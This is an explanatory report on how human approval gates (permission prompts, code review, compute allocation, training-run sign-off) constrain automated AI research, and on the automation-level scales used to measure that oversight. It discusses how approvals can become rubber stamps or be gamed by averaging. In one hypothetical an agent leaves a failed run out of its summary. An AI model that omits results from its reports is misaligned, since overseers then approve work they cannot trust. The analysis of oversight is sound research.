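# Measuring how much human approval constrains automated AI research and development

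## What is automated AI research, and where do humans approve it?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, from choosing ideas to running and analysing experiments. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now work this way daily. Their staff give tasks to agents, which are AI programs that can edit files, run commands and work for hours towards a given goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

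The companies still expect people to approve the important steps. A gate is a point where work cannot continue until a person approves the next step, and many people outside the companies want gates at those steps too. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, produced a list of "red lines" for AI. The first item in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI that can replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval" and human help. This includes AI that creates equally or more capable systems. The statement does not define what counts as approval. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes the two days of talks in Beijing that produced it.

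Human approval might address two concerns about automated AI research that *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes, both of which came up again at the expert workshop it reports on. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And if research speeds up, people have less time to notice a dangerous new ability and respond. People at AI companies have raised this second concern too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry slows down. An approval gate might help with the first concern by stopping bad changes and with the second by slowing the pace, but whether a particular gate does either has to be checked against evidence.

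### One cycle of research

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Thinking of hypotheses was vital but quick. Writing and debugging code took far longer, and agents have since taken over this part most fully.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if the company first removed near-duplicate web pages from the training data. (During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well.) The researcher may have come up with the idea or picked it from twenty that an AI agent suggested. Ideas don't need permission, so there is usually no approval gate at this step. Agents seem to do little of the choosing so far. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, using a task list from the research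 group Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that output.

An agent then writes the code for the filter. This may involve installing a program or deleting files, and many coding agents stop before such commands to show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the command. Once the filter works, the agent or the researcher submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague can review before anyone merges it into that code. Most people mean the colleague's approval when they talk about human review.

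Next, the researcher trains two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and compares them. This experiment takes compute (time on specialised chips), which every AI company is short of. The researcher can run a small trial within their own allowance, but a bigger one has to wait until somebody allocates the chips.

The agent plots the scores and concludes in a summary that filtering helps. This step requires no human approval, yet colleagues can start to believe the summary as soon as they read it, and a wrong one can misdirect months of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project that shows how much agents can do between points of human approval. People chose only the scoring and the problem, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The agents designed every experiment,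 and spent a total of 800 hours proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing findings with one another. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

If the filter looks good, the company may use it in the large training run that will produce its next model. The run will tie up a great many chips, and someone senior has to approve it. The last decision is whether to release the finished model. OpenAI states that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". However, Toner and colleagues found that companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public, so the model may have been helping to build its successor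 for some time before anyone approves its release.

### What keeps a gate shut

Software enforces some of these gates, while people follow others only by custom. The table shows the usual arrangement, but companies differ and publish little about their internal controls.

| Gate | What waits | What enforces the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One command by an agent | Software, though users can often switch the prompt off |
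| Approval of a pull request | A change to shared code | Software, if the company has set its code system to refuse unapproved changes; otherwise custom |
| Allocation of compute | An experiment above the researcher's allowance | Software caps the allowance; people decide who gets more |
| Sign-off of a large training run | The run that makes a new model | Mostly custom and company policy |
| Release | Access for customers | Policy and custom, with software limiting who can carry the decision out |

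The approval steps that software enforces most strictly are mostly for small actions. A program will block a single command until someone clicks to approve it, but approval for training a new model depends on people following the process they agreed to.

Software that requires human approval doesn't guarantee it either, because companies can loosen the settings and have reasons to. According to gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026), a second-hand account, OpenAI's engineers had until the end of March 2026 to make the default way of using agents safe and productive enough that most work would need no extra permissions. An outsider could hardly tell whether approval prompts disappeared because they were unnecessary or because engineers were tired of clicking through them. Partly for this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track what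 their AI systems have permission to do.

A program can require someone to press "approve", but it can't make them read what they are approving. Some checks also don't involve a person. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, a version of the company's model Claude, reads each proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This check is useful, but it provides no evidence about human approval.

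### Approving and watching

Much of the human role in automated AI research involves no approval step. An agent works while a person checks in from time to time and steps in if something seems wrong. Engineers sometimes describe a person who must approve each step as "in the loop" and a person who watches and may intervene as "on the loop". If the person does nothing, an agent that needs approval stops, which delays the work, while an agent that is only being watched continues and may run a faulty experiment. The scales that rank automation by level are based largely on this difference.

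People who work with AI agents have been moving from approving the agents' actions towards monitoring them. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the company's engineers as supervising autonomous digital teams, where they had once prompted an AI for each piece of code (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people inside and outside OpenAI who use Codex, the company's coding agent. More than a tenth of them ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone running that many agents probably could not weigh every command.

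In the six months before September 2026, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention can be anything from rescuing a task to clarifying an instruction, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors people caught. It also leaves out cases where someone should have intervened but didn't.

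### Two ways to constrain, and a test for each

Approval can constrain research by changing what goes through or by slowing the work down. Either can happen without the other, though people often confuse them. Suppose a pull request waits two days for a busy colleague, who then approves it without opening it. Approving a change without examining it is rubber-stamping, and in this case the approval step delayed the work without changing it. Now suppose an expert looks at each change within minutes, while the researcher is still waiting for chips, and sends one in twenty back with a serious fault. This review changes what goes through without delaying the research. A careful reviewer with a long queue does both. A permission prompt that the user approves by reflex does neither, although it may still determine who is blamed afterwards.

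In each case, the test is what would differ if the company removed the gate and changed nothing else. This means comparing which changes would be adopted with and without the gate, to measure its effect on the content of the work, and how long the same piece of work would take, to measure its effect on the pace.

The test rules out the most readily available measures, such as the rejection rate. A reviewer who approves a hundred changes out of a hundred may not be checking them, or may be so exacting that colleagues fix every fault before they submit. In the second case, the faults would return if the reviewer were removed. The rejection rate can also overstate a reviewer's effect. If a reviewer rejects ten faulty changes that automatic tests would have stopped an hour later, the rejections made no difference to what went through.

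Waiting time is misleading in a similar way, because work waits for several things at once. If a change waits *r* days for review and, at the same time, *w* days for chips, review adds a delay of *r* − *w* days, or zero if *w* is larger. Removing a two-day review therefore saves nothing if the chips are free after three days, but saves a day if they are free after one. As agents write code faster, review is more likely to be the longer wait, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The added delay measures only how much review slows the work, because a queue can be long even if the reviewer never refuses anything.

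The measured effect of a constraint also depends on whether the comparison covers one project or the whole company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall. These were security rules, with no person approving each step, but a human approval gate could easily have the same effect, sharply constraining one project while barely constraining the company's total activity.

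Researchers have to estimate the effect of an approval gate by experiment or comparison, because they cannot observe the same company with and without the gate at the same time. The figures that companies usually publish were not designed for making this estimate.

### How much code AI writes

The best-known of those figures is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Pichai said in April 2026 that the share was 75 per cent of new code at Google, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited that figure in October. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*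 (2026) reports that Greg Brockman put OpenAI's share at roughly 80 per cent, though he was speaking at a conference and added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing.

The three numbers have different bases, so it would be unwise to rank the companies by them. More importantly, they show nothing about review, because they measure only who wrote the code. Engineers at a company with a figure of 80 per cent might read every line or none. Anthropic's figure also counts only merged code, so it would be much the same whether reviewers had rejected a thousand faulty changes or approved them all.

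Two of the companies mention a human role. Pichai's figure was for code that AI had generated and engineers had approved, as The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) reports. Brockman said that a human is responsible for all the code OpenAI merges, according to Drecksler, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%*. These remarks establish that a person approves each change, or is at least responsible for it, but they don't indicate which changes would have been merged without human approval.

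Output per engineer is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity over quality. But the amount of review needed depends on quantity. If engineers still checked all of each other's code, each would have about eight times as much to read, and would have to spend far more hours on it or read far faster. Otherwise, some of the code would be left to the automated reviewer or not reviewed at all. The published figures do not show which of these has happened. Google may stop publishing the share of its code written by AI. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Pichai said in October 2026 that the percentage had lost its relevance and that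 the company now tracks productivity and quality.

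## What is a level of automation, and which scales exist for AI research?

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. On most scales, the person does everything at the lowest level, the machine does everything at the highest, and human approval falls somewhere in between. A level therefore gives some information about who decides, unlike the share of code that AI writes. Many such scales exist, and the same piece of research can rank near the top of one and in the middle of another.

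An example makes the differences easier to see. A training recipe specifies which data a company uses to train a model, in what proportions, and how strongly to adjust the model's numbers at each stage. Adjustments usually start large and shrink towards the end. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make training cheaper without making the models worse. The agent reads the logs of past runs and proposes shrinking the adjustments earlier. It trains some small models on the old recipe and some on the new one, compares their scores, writes a summary and opens a pull request. After the merge, every new training run uses the new recipe.

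The company can give the researcher different powers over that merge without changing the agent's own work. Under an approval rule, the agent cannot merge the change until the researcher agrees. Under a veto rule, the change merges after one day unless the researcher objects. Under a notice rule, the agent merges the change at once and tells the researcher afterwards.

### Ten levels, from options to silence

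The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles remotely. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed levels of automation to counter the common view at the time that a system is either automated or not. The table below lists their ten levels, with a last column added to show where human approval comes in.

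| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | No action |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | No action |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | No action |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | No action |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | No action |
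| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person if it decides the person should know | The action has already happened |
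| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person | Any action has already happened |

The approval rule for the recipe change is level 5, the veto rule is level 6 and the notice rule is level 7. If the agent only records its merges in a log the researcher can open, the level is 8. If it reports only the changes it rates as important, the level is 9.

Human approval is no longer required from level 6 onward. A busy or absent researcher blocks a change at level 5 but lets it through at level 6, which affects both the pace of the work and what goes into the recipe. If the researcher needs *r* days to get to the change and the veto window lasts *v* days, the change waits *r* days under the approval rule and at most *v* days under the veto rule. When *r* is greater than *v*, the veto rule lets the change merge unread. For a researcher who is three days behind,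 replacing approval with a one-day veto saves two days but removes the review.

Level 6 also covers very different amounts of protection, depending on how long the person has to veto. The 1978 version of the scale gave the person "plenty of time", while the version reprinted in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allowed only a restricted time. An hour and a week would both count, but only the week gives a researcher a realistic chance to rerun an experiment.

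### Four functions instead of one

The main purpose of the 2000 paper was to extend the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that the ten levels mostly describe how a system chooses and carries out actions, whereas machines also take over work that comes before any choice. They therefore rated four functions separately, each from low to high:

- **Gathering information.** A system with low automation might point a sensor where the operator wants it. A more automated one highlights some of the incoming data, or filters out the rest.
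- **Analysing information.** This includes predicting where a trend is heading and combining several measurements into one.
- **Deciding.** The ten levels apply most directly here.
- **Acting.** The authors' everyday example is a photocopier, which can leave the sorting and stapling to the user or do them itself.

Under the approval rule, the recipe change scores high on gathering because the agent picks which logs to read, and high on analysis because the agent makes the comparison and writes the summary. Deciding is at level 5. Acting also scores high because the agent performs the merge once the researcher agrees.

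At a second company, the agent might propose the same change while the researcher trains the small models and studies the scores. Deciding is still at level 5, but this researcher has evidence that the agent didn't prepare. At the first company, if the agent leaves a failed run out of its summary, the researcher may approve the change without learning of that run. The two approvals have the same rank on the 1978 scale, but they are probably not equally good at stopping a bad recipe. Rating the functions separately shows this difference.

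Parasuraman and colleagues intended the four ratings to help designers choose how much to automate. A designer would first consider the effects on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The levels in the 1978 report were not meant to guide design, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says in reply to critics who complained that they gave no such guidance.

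### Driving levels and the duty to watch

The best-known levels of automation are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, first issued them in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which divide the jobs of steering and controlling speed, watching the road, and taking over when something goes wrong between the driver and the car.

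At level 0 the driver does all of these. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the system also monitors the road, and the person must be ready to take over when it signals or when the vehicle has an obvious fault. At level 4 the system doesn't need a person to take over within certain limits, such as a particular district or type of road, and can bring the car to a safe state by itself. Level 5 removes those limits.

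The standard defines each role by what the designer expects of the person, not by what the person does. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car still counts as the user who stands ready to take over. Similarly, a car that its maker designed for level 4 stays at level 4 during road tests with a supervising driver on board. SAE International states that manufacturers assign the levels, and that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level.

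By analogy, the level of automation in the recipe change depends more on the researcher's duties than on the merge rule. If the company expects the researcher to spot faults in the agent's work, both the approval rule and the veto rule resemble level 2, because the agent does the work and a person is responsible for watching it. The notice rule could also be level 2 if the researcher has to monitor later training runs, but it looks more like level 4 if nobody has to watch. The level stays the same if the researcher approves every change without reading it, just as it does when the driver falls asleep.

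SAE International's standard also excludes decisions about where to go and when to travel from the driving task, and leaves them to the user. The equivalent in research is choosing which question to study, and people who worry about losing control of AI research care a good deal about that choice. A scale copied faithfully from the driving levels would have no place to record that an agent had taken over choosing the question. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the standard has evolved and the criticism it has drawn.

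### Scales for AI agents and AI research

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left for the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

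The paper illustrates the five levels with an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as suggesting search terms. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*, who edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's tasks at any time. At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can comment or request changes but may have no way to take direct control. At L4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence.

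The approval rule puts the recipe agent at L4. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do something dangerous poses similar risks to an agent that needs none. Their "user" can be another AI system, so if the company gave an AI reviewer the job of approving recipe changes, the agent would remain at L4 with no human involved in the merge.

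Feng and colleagues wrote about agents in general, while Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) focuses on AI research. The post gives the views of its three writers rather than those of Epoch AI as a whole. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its entries for computer scientists are too vague to track the work of an AI company. The post therefore starts from its own list of over sixty narrower tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, concerns watching training runs and fixing problems as they arise.

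The authors then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is marginal, perhaps useful for looking things up. At 2, it assists, giving a real speed-up while the human mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4, "Leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At 5, "Autonomous", it works from start to finish "with little or no human involvement".

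The word "approves" appears only at level 4, alongside two other duties, and the rubric doesn't specify which level applies when a human supervises but no longer approves. This matters more now that companies use the scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic has rated its own research with it, and recommends it for government reporting as one measure among several. According to the paper, companies hand over execution, review and decisions at different rates, so it proposes separate measures for review and for decisions.

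Other research groups have made their own scales, and the same number rarely means the same thing on different scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, the highest level is 4, where the researcher brings an idea and a rough plan and the agent runs experiments for hours or days. The recipe agent would be at this level. On the 0-to-5 scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the same agent would be at about 3, because it chooses and runs experiments on a question that a person has set. Level 5 on that scale requires a system that finds important problems by itself. The same name can also mean different things. A "consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scheme is a human whom the agent asks for advice, but in one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, the consultant is the AI.

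*AutoResearch AI* (2026) comes closest to treating approval separately. Its levels, L0 to L4, depend on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate results. At L2, AI does substantive research, sometimes across many steps, but people keep the authority to verify and accept it. The approval rule would put the recipe agent at L2, only halfway up the scale, even though the agent does nearly all of the work.

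*ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small open model for mathematics and web search, applies a five-level scale of autonomy to its developers' own work. At L3, AI manages routine work but humans must approve consequential decisions. At L4, AI plans, executes and iterates on its own within objectives that humans set. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each kind. They placed deployment engineering and the running and monitoring of experiments at L4, the design of model architectures and of learning algorithms at L2, and the other seven at L3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5.

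### The recipe change on each scale

The table gives a rating for the recipe change under each merge rule. The ratings involve some judgement, most of all for the driving levels, which SAE International did not design for research.

| Scale | Researcher must approve | Researcher has a day to object | Researcher learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four ratings | Deciding 5, the rest high | Deciding 6, the rest high | Deciding 7, the rest high |
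| SAE International, 0 to 5, by analogy | 2 | 2 | 2 if the researcher must keep watching, 4 if not |
| Feng and colleagues, L1 to L5 | L4 | Between L4 and L5 | L5, if the researcher can only watch or shut the agent down |
| Epoch AI, 0 to 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 | Probably 5 |
| *ZGCM-1*, L1 to L5 | L3 | L4 | L4 |

The scales differ most on the move from approval to veto, after which the agent no longer has to wait for a busy researcher. This move is a separate step on the 1978 scale and takes the agent from L3 to L4 on the *ZGCM-1* scale, but the driving levels may not distinguish the two at all. Feng and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for a veto, since an approver's silence stops the agent and an observer cannot reject individual changes. Under Epoch AI's rubric, a rater could reasonably decide that a researcher with a day to object still "supervises" and "course-corrects", and leave the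 rating at 4. A company could therefore replace all its approvals with one-day vetoes and report the same level.

The ratings also depend on what counts as part of the task. A rater who looks only at the experiments might choose 5 on Epoch AI's scale, because the agent ran them without help, but one who includes the researcher's original request and the approval at the end would choose 4.

### Units, raters and totals

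Measuring with these scales requires deciding what counts as one piece of work, who rates it, and how to combine many ratings into a statement about a project or company. The scales differ in how much of this they specify.

| Scale | Unit of work | Rater | Rule for combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | An action or job of unspecified size | Unspecified | None |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | One function of a system | The system's designer | None; the four ratings stay separate |
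| SAE International | One driving feature | The manufacturer | None; one car can have features at several levels |
| Feng and colleagues | One agent with given tools in a given setting | An outside body, using logs of the user's involvement | The agent must reach a pass mark on all the test tasks |
| Epoch AI | One of over sixty tasks | The authors, by judgement | Left open |

The biggest difficulty in applying the 1978 scale is choosing the unit of work to rate. While working on the recipe, the agent may run a thousand commands that nobody approves and then make one merge that the researcher must approve. Nearly all of the work is at level 7 or above if the unit is a command, but the level is 5 if the unit is the whole recipe change. The four-function version has the same problem, and would also need a definition of "high" for gathering, analysing and acting that two raters could apply to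 research and agree on. The driving levels would need a research equivalent of the driving feature and a written statement of what the company expects its staff to watch. Even then, they would describe only what the staff are supposed to do, and someone would have to check separately whether the staff do it.

Epoch AI has gone furthest in defining the unit to be rated. It splits a task whenever the parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. The weakness is that the ratings depend on the rater's judgment, and Epoch AI itself calls them "quite subjective". Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, and employees, who can, have an interest in the answer. The *ZGCM-1* team reduced part of this problem by using nine raters and publishing every individual rating, so readers can see where the raters disagreed, but all nine were rating their own project.

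Feng and colleagues propose assigning levels by a test, which they call an assisted evaluation, instead of by opinion. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at L5. If it fails, a standby user begins to approve or reject its requests, as at L4, and then gives more help in each round until the agent passes. The user's log of their actions determines the level. However, the result depends on the set-up. With the company's merge block in place, the recipe agent would stall in the first round and pass in the second, at L4. In a test environment without the block, the same agent might pass in the first round and rate L5. To learn anything about approval, evaluators would have to test the agent together with the company's actual controls.

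The ratings are hard to combine because the numbers give only an order. Suppose a company uses Epoch AI's scale to rate two tasks in each of two projects. The recipe project gets 3 and 3, and a data-filtering project gets 2 and 5. The averages are 3 and 3.5, which makes data filtering look more automated. That ranking depends on treating the steps between levels as equal, which the rubric does not establish. If the step from 2 to 3 were three times as large as the step from 3 to 4, and the ratings from 3 to 5 kept their values, a 2 would count as 0. Data filtering would then average 2.5, below the recipe project's 3. *ZGCM-1* warns against interpreting small differences between averages for this reason, and SAE International rules out fractional levels altogether.

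Reporting the share of tasks at level 4 or above avoids this problem, because the share depends only on the order of the levels, not on the size of the steps between them. The share is zero for the recipe project and one half for data filtering. The company still has to choose whether to weight tasks by number, by hours or by the compute they use. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that needs no weights. A company would report each task's level and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Under this rule, a single task at level 3 would keep a project from being flagged, even if the task were minor and the researcher had stopped reading the agent's recipe changes months before.

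## Why have researchers criticised levels of automation?

A rule that flags any research in which AI leads every task assumes that the level of automation shows how much control people have kept. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long disagreed about whether it does. Their evidence comes mostly from aircraft, control rooms and cars, but the objections also apply to any numerical threshold for automated AI research, such as a rule that a company must pause once its work reaches a certain level of automation.

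### Automation changes the work that people keep

In 1951 Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed which tasks people do better than machines and which tasks machines do better. Designers have since used similar lists to divide work between the two. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that such lists do not help people and machines to work together. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) A list treats a job as separate pieces, as if a machine could take over one piece without changing the others. According to Dekker and Woods, automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

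Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), compared the promised benefits of automation with what people had experienced. Automation was supposed to free people by taking over work and to reduce how much they need to know. It also creates new mental work, often at the wrong moment, and demands new knowledge, and people who no longer do the work may lack the context to make decisions about it. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, likewise criticised the belief that automation lets armed forces manage with fewer people and less training.

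Bradshaw and colleagues also cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use every improvement to do more work or do it faster. Suppose that a researcher used to spend four days on experiments for a new training recipe and one day checking the results. Now that an agent does the experiments, the researcher can still spend a day checking each recipe change if the company wants five a week, but only two hours if it wants twenty. The researcher approves every change in both cases, so the company stays at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale while the time for each check falls by three quarters.

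Defenders of levels can accept the objection that automation changes the rest of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens told designers to weigh such effects when they chose a level. The objection is a bigger problem for people who use the level alone. A threshold that consists only of a level would miss the move from five changes a week to twenty, so a regulator would also need to know how much work each reviewer has.

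### One number for many functions

The US military once invested heavily in defining levels of autonomy for its uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised it to stop. The board's task force had reviewed many studies of such levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. The task force also thought that the military was using too little autonomous technology, so its criticism did not come from distrust of the technology.

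The task force mainly argued that a mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once, and that people and computers can divide each function differently from one moment to the next. Software might plan a drone's route before take-off and fly it, while people decide what to do when the situation changes, so no single level describes the whole flight. The task force believed that Sheridan had meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction at a given time. Others had turned them into a roadmap, in which a vehicle sits at one level and each level is harder to build than the one below.

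Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" mixes up two properties: how well a machine can manage without help and how free it is to act. One number cannot represent both. The early Mars rovers, for example, could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake would have had serious consequences.

Some organisations have tried levels and given them up. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group on airlines whose early policies ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that do not fit a single ranking. After some experience, several airlines dropped the rigid levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.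 Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes. That is only an anecdote, but the speaker's technical group had spent five or six meetings on the question.

One response is to rate each function separately, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that this leads to a separate description of every situation and loses the general predictions that made levels attractive. That loss may not matter much for a threshold, because a regulator can write a rule about one decision, such as merging a change to a training recipe, without predicting how people will behave. But the rule has to apply at all times. A company might require approval for fifty weeks of the year, then give reviewers only one day to veto each change in the two weeks before a large training run, when delays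 cost the most. Rating the whole year as 5, the level for required approval, would miss the two weeks when review mattered most.

### An average can fall while approvals disappear

Even the order of the levels is less certain than their numbering implies. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that it is not always clear whether one action ranks above another. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe report in Technology and Society (2020) that the 2018 edition of the driving standard called its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". If the levels are nominal, their numbers are only names, like bus route numbers, and averaging them is meaningless.

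Sheridan and Verplank's levels are ordered around the point where approval stops, but averaging them can still mislead. Suppose a regulator requires a company's average level to be no higher than 5, and the company makes ten types of change to its models. At first, an agent proposes every change and a person approves it (level 5). The company then has people make the decisions again for five minor types, with the computer only listing the options (level 2). For the five most important types, it lets agents merge their changes and tell people afterwards (level 7). The average falls to 4.5, so the company still meets the requirement even though nobody approves the most important changes before they are merged.

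| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five minor types of change | Level 5 | Level 2 |
| Five important types of change | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Average level | 5 | 4.5 |
| Types of change that can merge without approval | 0 | 5 |

The average has fallen, so the company appears less automated and complies with the rule, even though agents can now merge the most important changes before anyone sees them.

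Like an average of Epoch AI's ratings, this one treats the steps between levels as equal. If level 7 were numbered 9, the average would be 5.5 and the same company would be breaking the rule. Counting the types of change above level 5 avoids this problem, though the count still depends on how the company groups its changes into types.

### What happens when the automation fails

Ranking systems from less to more automated is enough for some kinds of research, and defenders of levels have used such rankings to look for general effects of automation on people. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) presents the degree of automation as a trade-off that designers can use. A more automated system helps people more while it works but leaves them in a worse position when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

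The main evidence for it comes from a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), and three of the four had helped to write it. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it had a higher level within a function, took over a later function such as choosing an action, or both. The researchers had no way to rank a system with a lot of early automation against one with a little late automation, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

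Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, treating results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, three systems make three pairs, and if the more automated system did better in two of them and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Tau runs from −1 to +1, and ties need a small correction. The table gives the average tau for the main measures, including situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next.

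| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

These numbers measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how large the changes were, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34 per cent.

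The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure is weaker evidence because only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both share authors with the meta-analysis. If the pattern holds for AI research, the risk would rise once an agent goes from summarising past training runs to choosing the new recipe. A person might still approve every change at that point, so a threshold triggered only when human approval ends could come too late.

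Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these results apply to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used non-students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Tau for performance while the automation worked showed no clear pattern across the four (−0.82, 0, 0 and +1). Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

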